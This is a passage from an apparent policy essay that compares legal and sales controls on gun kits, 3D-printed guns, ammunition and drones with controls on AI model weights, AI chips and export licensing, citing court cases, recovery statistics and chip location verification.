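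Most of these factors count against treating weights as speech. Weights resemble object code more than source code, since nobody can understand them by reading them. The usual recipient loads them into a program and runs them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, concludes that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. He and Krause, who wrote the Third Circuit's opinion, both rely on Orin Kerr's point that a thing isn't speech just because people can learn from it.

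Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights are data rather than instructions, and that a language model is an encoded compilation of other people's speech. He argues that its developer chooses what goes in, much as an editor does, and that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that presenting a curated compilation of other people's speech is expressive. Paradis adds that the unreadability of weights doesn't settle whether they are speech, since a digital photograph is also just numbers until software decodes it.

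He is right about readability, but the comparison with a photograph is limited. Decoding a photograph returns the picture somebody took, whereas running a model produces sentences that its developer has never seen and might disagree with. His argument about editorial choice is stronger. It would matter most if a government blocked a model because of its political slant, and least if it did so because tests showed that the model could break into hospital networks. Krause observed that laws against distributing ransomware are not automatically unconstitutional, but a model is a harder case because the same file can also write poems and answer questions about history.

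Publishers may also find weights easier to defend than gun files, because a language model produces text, which people have a right to read, whereas a printer turns a gun file into a pistol. Corbin Barthold of TechFreedom, a technology-policy group, argues that this right extends to what AI systems write. Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on weights might violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but answers that most people use models on a company's servers and don't need the weights. That answer is weaker for people whose questions are too private to send to a company, or whose provider has cut them off.

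The outcome may depend on which standard a court applies. Paradis wants strict scrutiny, which requires a law to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a court applied intermediate scrutiny instead, as courts did with DVD-unlocking code, a restriction based on a model's tested abilities would have a reasonable chance of surviving. A duty to test would probably be easier to defend than a ban, because the developer could still publish. The First Amendment also limits compelled speech, so rules that force a developer to publish its opinions about risk raise a separate problem.

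### The case for open release

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company switched the models off for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The next day, the Chinese developer Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that any business could download the model and run it on its own hardware, according to Lawfare. A day after that, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen.

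The government later eased its order, but a business that had built its products on Fable 5 had still lost them overnight, which could not have happened this way if it had been running downloaded weights. This is probably the most persuasive argument for open models outside the United States, where customers depend on both a foreign company and its government.

Privacy is another advantage. A hospital can run a model on patients' records without sending the records to anyone, whereas customers who fine-tune OpenAI's closed models have to upload their data to its servers, as Nobel and colleagues note.

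Researchers need open weights to modify a model and examine its internals. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, told Axios that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research". But some questions also require the training data. Nobel and colleagues mention models' frequent use of the word "delve", which outsiders can notice but cannot trace to its source without that data.

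Open models also put pressure on the prices and terms of closed ones. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that in July 2026, 235 companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia, Amazon and eventually OpenAI, signed a letter defending open models. The signatories argued that closed models are not inherently safe, because they can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Many of these companies would profit from wider use of open models (Nvidia sells the chips that run them), but having fewer open models would still reduce competition by leaving customers with fewer alternatives.

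### The case for withholding the most dangerous models

Amodei replied to the letter in a statement published by Anthropic. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and opposed banning them. He also opposed banning American businesses from using Chinese models, because likely attackers are seldom legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic sells closed models and would gain if a rule kept rivals' weights off the market, so his motives deserve the same suspicion as Nvidia's. But the tests he proposed would burden Anthropic too.

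He disagreed mainly with the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He expects the opposite in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with materials that are easy to get, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well. The balance is less clear for software, because a defender with the same model can sometimes fix a flaw within hours.

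In *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source project Drupal, suggests a two-part test for the rare cases in which a government might block a release. The release would have to make catastrophic harm much easier than other available tools already do, and blocking it would have to meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving it to another country or website. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

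This is a sensible test, but he also wants "clear evidence" on both parts, which may be too much to ask before a release. If a government wrongly delays a harmless model, its users lose a few months and can often use the hosted version in the meantime, but if it wrongly allows a dangerous one, nobody can undo the release. The Fifth Circuit reasoned similarly about the Liberator, and that reasoning is much stronger for a model that only its developer has.

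The second condition is harder to meet. Blocking an American model would achieve little if a Chinese developer planned to publish an equivalent one a month later. Amodei accepts that testing would have to include China to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible, since an engineered pandemic would threaten China too. An agreement on hacking seems less likely, because the two governments hack each other.

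Without banning anything, governments could also ask developers to wait two or three months between offering a hosted version of a model and releasing its weights. Moonshot planned a gap of eleven days for Kimi K3. A longer gap would give outside testers a chance to find a serious danger while the developer could still do something about it, and the only drawback for users of the downloadable version would be the wait.

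## Controls on the sale of gun kits, parts and drones

Unlike gun files and model weights, gun kits spread only through sales, and from 2022 American governments took advantage of this by restricting those sales. Of all the controls on home-made guns, this one is the most likely to have worked. However, it did not reach printed guns, and the figures are harder to interpret than they first appear.

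### Why kits were a gap in the law

Federal law requires companies in the firearms business to have a licence. Manufacturers must put a serial number on every gun, and dealers must run a background check on each buyer. The Gun Control Act of 1968 defines a firearm as a weapon that fires a projectile with an explosive or "may readily be converted" to do so. A frame or receiver counts as a firearm by itself, but the Act defines neither word. The Act lets people make guns for themselves without putting serial numbers on them.

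Kit companies took advantage of both points. They sold nearly finished frames, often advertised as "80%" complete, with the remaining parts and tools. ATF had not previously considered such frames finished enough to count as firearms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds ATF “Ghost Gun” Regulation in Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Buyers could therefore have a kit delivered to their homes without a serial number or a background check. The companies also sold their products in bulk, according to the California Department of Justice's *California’s Fight Against the Ghost Gun Crisis*.

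Some home-made guns came from small illegal workshops rather than hobbyists. ATF reviewed 316 trafficking investigations that it had opened between 2017 and 2021 and that involved home-made guns. Where agents knew how the guns had reached the market, 63% of cases involved making guns without a licence and 64% involved private individuals dealing in guns without one. About a third of the traffickers whose background ATF knew were convicted felons, who could not legally have bought a gun from a dealer. A background check on one kit buyer could therefore prevent several guns from being made.

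### What the 2022 rule requires

ATF closed most of this gap with a rule that took effect on 24 August 2022. A kit now counts as a firearm if its buyer can readily turn it into a working gun, and a partly finished frame or receiver counts if its buyer can readily complete it. Raw material, such as an unformed block of metal, does not count.

ATF weighs eight factors to decide what "readily" means, including the time, skill, equipment and money needed. It can also consider the tools, instructions and advertising that come with a product. A company that ships a frame with everything needed to finish it will therefore struggle to argue that it is selling only a piece of plastic.

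Sellers of these products need a licence and must add serial numbers, keep records and run background checks. They must also verify that buyers are at least 21, according to WHYY's *Supreme Court upholds Biden rule requiring serial numbers and background checks*. A licensed dealer who acquires an unmarked home-made gun has seven days to mark it. But the rule doesn't require people to mark guns they make for their own use, so it changed little for anyone with a 3D printer.

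Serial numbers help the police even when a background check fails to stop a sale. ATF's *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* reports that the bureau identified a purchaser in 77% of the crime-gun traces police requested between 2017 and 2021. That person may have sold the gun or had it stolen, but detectives can at least question them. Detectives usually have no purchaser to question when the weapon is a ghost gun, because it has no serial number to trace.

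### The Supreme Court's decision in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*

Gun owners and kit companies sued before the rule took effect. A federal judge in Texas and the Fifth Circuit agreed that ATF had gone further than the Gun Control Act allowed, but the rule stayed in force during the government's appeal. On 26 March 2025, the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two.

Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion relied on how people name man-made things. We call an unfinished object by its intended purpose, as when a writer calls her draft a novel when she asks a friend to read it. A kit can therefore be a "weapon" before anyone assembles it. Gorsuch also pointed out that the Act expressly covers starter guns, which need some work before they can fire a bullet. Some kits needed no more work than that. A person who had never seen Polymer80's "Buy Build Shoot" kit made a working pistol from it in 21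 minutes.

Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Congress had included "may readily be converted" in its definition of a weapon but not in its reference to frames and receivers. This is a good argument about unfinished frames sold alone, but a weaker one about complete kits, which have little use except to be made into guns.

The Court decided only that the rule is lawful for at least some products. Howe notes in *Supreme Court upholds regulation on “ghost guns”* that the justices left room for challenges over particular products. They did not consider whether the rule violates the Constitution, because the challengers had argued only that it conflicted with the Act.

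### The rule in late 2026

The rule is still in force for most sellers, but a Texas court has made an exception that could grow. In August 2026, Judge Reed O'Connor, who had ruled against ATF in the earlier case, held that the rule's main definitions are unconstitutional. His order protects Defense Distributed and the Second Amendment Foundation's members and covers four of Defense Distributed's products, including a build kit, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026).

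O'Connor gave two reasons. He found the rule too vague, because its eight factors have no fixed weights and ATF can consider other factors, so a seller has to rely on "guesswork and intuition". He also found it violated the right to bear arms. The government had compared the rule to colonial laws on testing gun barrels and storing gunpowder, but he replied that those laws were meant to prevent accidents, not to help police trace guns.

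The objection about vagueness is serious because people can go to prison for breaking the rule. But if the line were precise, companies would redesign their kits to stop just short of it, much as they did when they advertised frames as 80% complete. ATF could compromise by publishing more rulings on specific products, so that sellers know which ones the rule covers without getting a formula to design around.

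The order also covers the foundation's future members, so buyers may be able to come under it by joining. Josh C reports in *Federal Judge Rules Biden-Era ‘Ghost Gun’ Rule Unconstitutional* that Everytown Law expected an appeal, while Gun Owners of America urged the Justice Department not to file one. The department had defended the rule until then, but it may not keep doing so. The president ordered it not to appeal a different ruling that loosened gun restrictions, according to CBS News' *Trump ordered DOJ not to appeal ruling that loosened limits* (2026).

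ATF could also change the rule. In May 2026, ATF's *New Era of Reform Questions and Answers* described a continuing legal review but no proposed change to the definitions. According to *ATF Announces Historic Firearms Regulatory Reform Package Emphasizing Modernization and Burden Reduction*, the bureau has proposed ending the rule's requirement that dealers keep their records indefinitely and is considering a limit of 20 or 30 years. Either limit would probably prevent few traces, because police recover the typical traced pistol about three years after its last known retail sale.

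### Lawsuits and the closure of Polymer80

By early 2025, at least 17 states and the District of Columbia had their own laws on home-made guns, in addition to ATF's regulation of kits, and several state and city governments had sued companies that sold the kits. The main target of these lawsuits was Polymer80, a Nevada company. By Baltimore's count, Polymer80 products accounted for about 90% of the ghost guns that the city's police recovered.

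The District of Columbia won a judgment of about $4 million against Polymer80 in 2022. In 2023 the company agreed to pay $5 million to settle a case brought by Los Angeles, and in 2024 it agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle one brought by Baltimore. Both settlements also restricted its sales. Polymer80 shut down later in 2024, before the Supreme Court ruled on whether its kits were firearms.

Nobody knows how much of this the lawsuits caused, because the federal rule had already removed the kits' main attraction, that people could buy them without a background check. But a fine or settlement also takes money from a company immediately, whereas Polymer80 could hope that the courts would eventually strike down the rule. Other sellers had reason to take the lawsuits seriously, particularly after a jury awarded Baltimore $62 million in April 2025 against Hanover Armory, a Maryland shop that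 had sold Polymer80's kits.

### Recoveries before and after the rule

Ghost guns spread quickly before governments acted. Chicago police recovered two in 2016 and 455 in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why law enforcement fears new 'ghost gun' bans won't stop the surge*. Police in Washington, D.C., recovered three in 2017 and 346 in 2021, and Los Angeles police recovered 1,921 in 2021.

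The national rise from about 1,600 traced ghost guns in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023, the first full year under the rule, appears to show that the rule failed. The 2023 total was the highest on record, according to The Trace (2025). But it includes conversion devices, which have been illegal throughout and have little to do with kits. Subtracting them changes the picture:

| Year | All privately made firearms | Conversion devices | Remainder |
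|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 5,926 | 658 | 5,268 |
| 2020 | 8,504 | 148 | 8,356 |
| 2021 | 19,273 | 1,542 | 17,731 |
| 2022 | 27,232 | 2,924 | 24,308 |
| 2023 | 27,490 | 5,816 | 21,674 |

Without conversion devices, the count rose by 37% in 2022 and fell by 11% in 2023. The exact size of the fall is uncertain because a separate breakdown by weapon type in the same ATF report gives fewer conversion devices. But the count without them would have fallen even if ATF had overcounted the devices by a quarter or more.

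California's figures continue for longer. Recoveries there fell in 2022 for the first time in a decade of record-keeping, and by 2023 they were more than 23% below their 2021 peak, according to The Trace (2024). The state now reports a fall of 17% in 2025 and 37% since 2021. If these figures all come from the same series, recoveries in 2024 were

0.63 / 0.83 ≈ 0.76

of the peak, or about 24% below it. So most of the decline came in two bursts, before 2024 and in 2025, with almost no change in between.

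San Diego County reported a 39% fall in 2024, according to the Times of San Diego (2025), while the statewide figure seems not to have changed. The county credited its ban on ghost guns and its lawsuits against the companies behind them. It also filed 368 criminal charges connected with ghost-gun seizures that year, so arrests may explain part of the fall.

We would expect a control on new sales to produce a slow decline, since guns last for decades. Baltimore's police commissioner told Good Morning America that it would take years to clear the ghost guns already on the street. Kits that people bought before August 2022 will keep turning up in these counts, and the rule's effect should grow as police seize them.

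### Falling violence and better reporting

Ghost-gun recoveries could have fallen because violence fell. ATF notes that homicides dropped by double-digit percentages in many large cities in 2023, and that murders fell a further 17.5% nationally in 2024, according to preliminary figures. If there are fewer shootings, police may seize fewer guns of every kind.

This doesn't explain the national fall in 2023. Police sent ATF 622,732 trace requests in 2022 and 654,064 in 2023, a rise of 5%, so ghost guns without conversion devices fell from about 3.9% of requests to 3.3%. Better reporting doesn't explain the fall either, because officers were still learning to recognise ghost guns, which should have raised the count.

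Falling violence is a much better explanation in California. The California Department of Justice (2026) reports that the state's gun homicide rate reached a record low in 2024, and that many of its cities have cut homicides by more than half since 2021, a larger fall than the 37% for ghost guns. Fewer ghost guns may have contributed to the fall in homicides, but they are unlikely to have caused most of it, because most crime guns are ordinary ones. To separate the two, researchers would need to know whether ghost guns have fallen as a share of all guns that California police recover.

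California also relaxed its method for matching recovered guns to sales records, which made about 23,000 more guns traceable, according to KEYT. This probably had little effect on the ghost-gun count, because ghost guns have no serial numbers to match.

Comparing states gives a rough idea of whether California's additional laws helped. ATF received about 4,200 ghost guns a year from California in 2017–2021 and 10,600 a year in 2022–2023, including conversion devices. (The bureau reports an average of 5,218 for the earlier period, but it seems to have divided five years of recoveries by four.) In the rest of the country, the annual average rose from 3,421 to 16,799. California's count grew by a factor of 2.5, compared with almost five elsewhere.

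This is weak evidence that California's laws worked. Ghost guns became common there first, so their numbers had more room to grow in other states, where police may also have started reporting them later. A more convincing study would compare states that passed kit laws with similar states that relied on the federal rule. It would count kit guns separately, as a share of all guns police recovered.

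### Displacement to printed guns, conversion devices and stolen guns

Gun printing was already growing for other reasons before the federal rule on kits took effect. Online sharing of gun files took off in 2019 and surged in 2021 and 2022, mostly before the rule, while printers got cheaper and the designs improved. Everytown's *Printing Violence* (2025) argues that printing accelerated as kits became harder to buy, and some people who would have bought a kit surely did buy a printer instead.

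The number of printed guns also looks too small to have offset the fall in kit guns, at least in California. San Francisco, which has about 2% of the state's population, has recovered only about 10 printed guns a year. At the same rate, California would recover about 500 a year. Annual recoveries of all ghost guns in the state, including printed ones, have fallen by thousands since 2021. San Francisco may be unusual, and police may fail to recognise some printed parts, but the estimate would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion.

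The number of conversion devices has grown much faster, almost doubling in 2023. But they are a poor substitute for a kit because they are useless without a gun to put them in. The state figures are also evidence against the idea that kit laws push people towards conversion devices. California had more ghost guns than any other state and some of the strictest kit laws, but it accounted for only 305 of the 11,088 conversion devices that police traced from 2019 to 2023. Florida, which has no comparable kit law, accounted for 1,942. Conversion devices are a serious problem, but controls on kits can't be the main reason for their growth.

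Stolen guns are probably the most important substitute. According to ATF, Americans reported more than a million guns stolen between 2017 and 2021, and private citizens reported over 95% of them. A criminal who can no longer order a kit will often find it easier to buy a stolen gun than to learn 3D printing. It is unknown how often criminals switched from kits to stolen guns, because nobody asks people who buy stolen guns whether they would have preferred a kit.

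Teenagers may have fewer alternatives, so they are a good group to check for an effect of the rule. The early figures are discouraging. Among people found with ghost guns whose age police recorded, the share aged 17 or under rose from 3.8% in 2017–2021 to 6.0% in 2022–2023. But the later period includes nearly eight months before the rule took effect, and many of the guns were probably made even earlier. Figures for 2025 would be a much fairer test.

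### What a home maker still has to buy

The 2022 rule controls the frame or receiver, which is also the easiest part to make with a 3D printer. The parts that contain the pressure of a shot, such as the barrel, are much harder to make at home, but federal law lets anyone buy them without a background check.

Most printed guns in the United States combine a printed frame with these commercial parts, according to Everytown. Their makers print the only part that would require a background check and openly buy the parts that are difficult to make. Controlling only the frame made sense when nobody could make one without machine tools, but a law written today would probably control the barrel too.

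SB 704, a California law that took effect in January 2026, generally requires people to buy gun barrels in person from a licensed dealer (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Releases Informational Bulletin on New Ghost Gun Laws*, 2025). From July 2027, dealers will also have to check buyers' eligibility. A federal version would be more effective, because barrels are durable and easy to carry across a state line, and Californians might buy them in Nevada or Arizona.

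Controls on the printer and its plastic are much less promising because people use both for many other things. In October 2026, San Diego County sued Polymaker, a maker of printing plastic, over its alleged marketing ties to printed guns (Edwards, 2026, *San Diego County Sues Filament Maker Over Its 2A Ties*). The lawsuit relies on laws against unfair competition and false advertising. A win might stop a company from marketing to gun makers, but they could still use the same plastic that other people buy for toys and plant pots.

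Unlike many gun parts, ammunition can't be made on a 3D printer. Every gun needs it, and owners have to buy more after using it. Federal law prohibits felons from having ammunition but does not require sellers to check whether a customer is a felon. California has required checks since 2019, though gun owners have challenged that law in court.

### Europe and Australia

The EU and Australia control more of what a home maker needs:

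| | US federal law | EU | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame or receiver | Background check from a dealer | Authorisation | Licence |
| Barrel and similar parts | No check | Authorisation | Licence |
| Ammunition | No check | Usually only for a gun the buyer may own | Licence |

These rules have not stopped people from printing guns, and Oceania and Europe are among the regions with the most recorded cases. In 2022, police in Western Australia charged an 18-year-old after finding what they described as a working printed gun made from about A$40 of material. In 2023, a Finnish court convicted members of a far-right group who had made guns with a 3D printer while preparing attacks.

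Designers have also responded to controls on parts. Everytown describes a growing class of guns with only a few unprinted components, which no country regulates because they were not made for firearms. These designs let people in Europe get around the rules on barrels, and they are becoming more reliable. The rules did have some value, though it is shrinking. Volunteers needed years to produce good alternatives, and following one of these designs takes more work than ordering the parts, as an American can.

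Controls on ammunition are harder to avoid by redesigning a gun, but people can make their own ammunition. The man who killed the former Japanese prime minister Shinzo Abe in 2022 used a home-made gun and home-made gunpowder. The Halle attacker reportedly made ammunition as well as weapons. Both men killed people despite strict controls on ammunition. The controls did force them to spend longer preparing, which gave them more opportunities to fail or attract attention.

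How much these controls prevent is hard to measure. Deadly attacks with printed guns are rare in Europe and Australia, but so are deadly attacks with other guns, for many reasons besides the difficulty of getting ammunition. Reports of arrests often don't mention whether the suspect had cartridges or where he got them. If police routinely recorded this, researchers could see how many people had made a gun but failed to get ammunition for it.

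The United States could not expect the same results from these rules. Americans buy billions of cartridges a year and already have large stocks at home. Checks on buyers would mostly affect hunters and target shooters, and a criminal could ask a friend to buy for him. Checks might still help keep ammunition from teenagers and others who have no such friend. The case for them is much stronger in countries where few people own guns, because a person who prints a gun there may not know anyone with a legal supply.

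### The American restriction on foreign drones

The US restriction on foreign-made drones shows that a sales control can be strict without doing much to prevent misuse. On 22 December 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and their main components to its list of equipment that threatens national security. Companies need the FCC's approval to import or sell anything that transmits by radio in the United States, and products on the list cannot get new approvals, so new foreign models cannot enter the market. The FCC soon made temporary exceptions for some drones, including ones that the Pentagon had vetted.

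Congress had started this process with a 2024 law, aimed mainly at DJI, that gave security agencies a year to review the company's equipment. The government worried that Chinese drones could send data to China or stop working in a crisis, and it wanted American companies to build more drones. Officials also mentioned the danger of attacks at events such as the football World Cup.

People can keep flying the drones they have, and shops can keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier. This avoids punishing owners for buying a legal product, but the restriction will take years to change which drones people fly. The drone seizures at the World Cup came about six months after the restriction took effect.

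Replacing every Chinese drone with an American one would do little to prevent the main kinds of misuse. A careless pilot can fly either kind into the path of an aeroplane, and a smuggler needs only a drone that can lift a parcel. The kit rule requires the seller to check the buyer, whereas the drone restriction depends on where the drone was made and lets anyone buy an approved one. American drones usually cost more, which may reduce the number of careless pilots but also the number of farmers and roof inspectors who use drones.

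The restriction on components could matter more for home-built drones. It covers motors, batteries, radios and flight controllers, and people who build their own drones rely heavily on foreign ones. If these parts became scarce, home-built drones, including those without Remote ID, would be harder to make. For now, builders can still use parts already in the country.

Proposals to keep Chinese AI models out of American companies have the same limitation.

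### Why kits were easier to control than printed guns

The kit trade had few important sellers. When one company makes about 90% of the ghost guns that a city recovers, a few lawsuits can reach most of the supply. Polymer80 also had a factory, assets and a reputation, so it couldn't simply move its business to an anonymous account.

Its sales were visible too. Investigators could read the advertisements, order a kit themselves and follow the payment and the parcel without searching anyone's home or computer. A rule could also apply at the point of sale, because the seller already dealt with every buyer and could add a background check.

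The kits were also hard to replace at first, because someone without metalworking skills had no other easy way to make a reliable pistol at home. Cheap printers are changing that, and the federal rule will matter less each year unless it also covers parts that people can't print. The rule still has some effect, because making a gun from a printable design takes more patience than finishing a kit, and many of Polymer80's customers presumably wanted the convenience.

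A downloadable model offers almost none of these opportunities, since there is usually no payment to trace and anyone with a copy can share it. The processors that run the largest models are closer to gun kits, because few companies make them and they can't be downloaded.

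## Controls on the sale of computing hardware

AI chips have even fewer important suppliers than gun kits did, since Nvidia sells most of them and only a few factories can produce them. But the chips have far more ordinary uses than gun parts. A barrel is useful only in a gun, whereas people use the same graphics card to run AI models, play games, edit video and design buildings. A card also needs no recurring supply like ammunition, so its owner can run models on it for years and pay only for electricity.

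How much a hardware control could achieve depends first on how much hardware a dangerous model needs.

### How much memory a model needs

Memory usually decides which models a home user can run. A slow card still produces an answer eventually, but a card that can't hold the weights has to keep fetching them from elsewhere, which makes most large models too slow to be useful. The weights take up as much memory as their file size, which is parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8. At 4 bits, a model with 30 billion parameters needs

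30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes

or 15 GB. A high-end consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB, so the model fits. A model with one trillion parameters needs 500 GB, about 16 times the memory of the largest of these cards.

The card also has to store intermediate results for every token in the conversation, so that the program doesn't recalculate them each time it adds a word. This store, called the key-value cache, takes up

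*2 × layers × heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens*

where layers are the successive stages of the network and heads are parallel units within each layer. With 60 layers, 8 heads and 128 two-byte numbers per head, which would be a plausible design for a 30-billion-parameter model, the cache grows by about 0.25 MB per token. A 32,000-token conversation, as long as a novella, adds 8 GB. Together with the weights, that nearly fills a 24 GB card. Some newer designs need a much smaller cache.

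Using only some of a model's parameters for each token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part of the model, according to the blog Intelligibberish (2026). The blog lists speeds of 100 to 120 tokens per second on an RTX 4090, a 24 GB consumer card, for a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses about 3 billion parameters for each token. It lists 30 to 40 for a smaller Qwen model that uses all of its 27 billion parameters.

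People with more money can combine several cards or buy a computer with a large shared memory. In 2025 Apple sold a desktop computer for about $10,000 with 512 GB of memory, enough to hold DeepSeek-R1 at 4 bits per parameter. So no sharp line separates models that run at home from models that don't, although few people will spend that much.

### How soon frontier abilities reach one consumer card

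In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models able to run on a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then costing under $2,500, lagged frontier models by 6 to 12 months. It warned that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

A more recent comparison suggests a similar lag. Intelligibberish's May 2026 ranking lists the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model at 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the top score in September 2025, also 77.2%, so the lag is at most eight months. But this is only one test, every developer knows it well, and compressing the model to fit the card may lower its score.

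Osman (2026), in *The Desktop Frontier*, forecast that one RTX 5090 would match GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model released in June 2026, in roughly 18 months. GLM-5.2 was itself behind the closed frontier. If it trailed by the four months that Epoch AI found on average for the best open-weight models in 2026, the total lag would be

4 + 18 = 22 months

Osman meant this as an optimistic forecast for home users, but it implies a much longer wait than Epoch AI estimated. Small models may do well on benchmarks and still lack much of the information stored in a large model.

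It is hard to say whether the lag before comparable models can run on a single card is shrinking. Epoch AI once estimated that open-weight models of any size lagged by 5 to 22 months, so a lag of four months is a big improvement. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the gap widened slightly after October 2025. Four months can also mean a substantial difference in ability, in this case similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

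A reasonable guess is that a new AI ability takes between six months and two years to reach a single consumer graphics card. While only large servers can run it, sales controls on those servers could keep it from people at home. After that, the controls would have to cover gaming computers.

### Export licences for advanced chips

The United States has required licences to export advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), roughly the trillions of operations a chip can do per second multiplied by the number of bits in each. The main threshold is 4,800.

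The RTX 4090 rates about 5,300, which is over the limit, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D. It has the same 24 GB of memory and can therefore hold the same models. Gun-kit companies similarly sold frames just unfinished enough to fall outside the law. A speed limit makes more sense for BIS's main purpose of slowing the training of large models.

The January 2025 rule that restricted the weights of closed models but not open ones also required licences to export chips to many more countries, according to BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the rule left out open weights because American export rules don't cover published technology. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, so each release of a more powerful open model would have exempted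 more closed models. BIS said in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of the January 2025 rule, including the category for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The exemption for open weights has no effect for now because the control it limited no longer exists.

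The November rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for qualifying American-owned buyers. BIS worries that chips sent to these countries will end up in China. The rule also requires a licence for chips in any data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. Before this, a Chinese company could avoid the ban on shipments by renting the same chips abroad.

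The threshold of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips. At 4 bits, the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.5 TB, so about 24 H100s with 80 GB of memory each would be enough to run it. A Chinese company could therefore rent enough chips to run about 30 copies without reaching the threshold. That may be acceptable for a rule aimed at training, but the rule has little effect on the use of a finished model.

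Congress may soon tighten the controls through three bills that are not yet law. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that leaders had agreed to attach them to the annual defence bill. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would restrict the machines that make advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would require checks on where exported chips are.

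These controls probably affect locally run models more through developers than through users. Chinese companies publish many of the leading open weights, and they need chips to train them. Yet after four years of restrictions, the best Chinese open-weight model is only about half as far behind the closed frontier as the best American one, by Raschka's count, so a shortage of chips is not the only thing that holds open models back. Chinese developers might be closer still without the restrictions, but a company that lacks the chips to serve many customers itself may also have more reason to give its weights away.

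### How a chip can show where it is

Smuggling makes export licences less effective. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of chip smuggling, although vendors at a market in Shenzhen were openly selling Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At a Senate hearing in December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

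One way to catch them is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it. The signal can't travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

In optical fibre, a signal covers about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Singapore sends a message to a chip and gets a reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is within about 200 km. If the chip were in Shenzhen, some 2,600 km away, the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem further away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the chip's key.

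Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification can place a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not one warehouse from another. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. But a disconnected chip would still be on a list of chips sold, so the authorities could ask its buyer to produce it, which they can't do with a drone that isn't broadcasting Remote ID.

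As drafted, the Chip Security Act would accept inspections of data centres or statements from the companies that own the chips instead of this method, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The original text from May 2025 gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location checks. A version that a House committee passed in March 2026 allowed a year, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). Rehman's objection to "periodic" inspections is sound, because a data centre that knows when the inspectors are coming can arrange for the right number of chips to be there.

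The industry's technical objections now look weaker. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software, which can check locations (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), but it gave no start date.

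Nvidia has also objected to back doors and kill switches. The bill's text, as quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, does not require a "kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip in the wrong country would keep working, so the location check is more like Remote ID than DJI's old no-fly zones. The check would reveal where the chip was, but nothing about the model running on it.

### Identity checks for rented computers

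A criminal who needs 24 H100s for a week will probably rent them. At an illustrative $3 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $1,700 a day, whereas buying them would cost several hundred thousand dollars. A renter also controls the software, and the cloud company doesn't normally look at what he runs.

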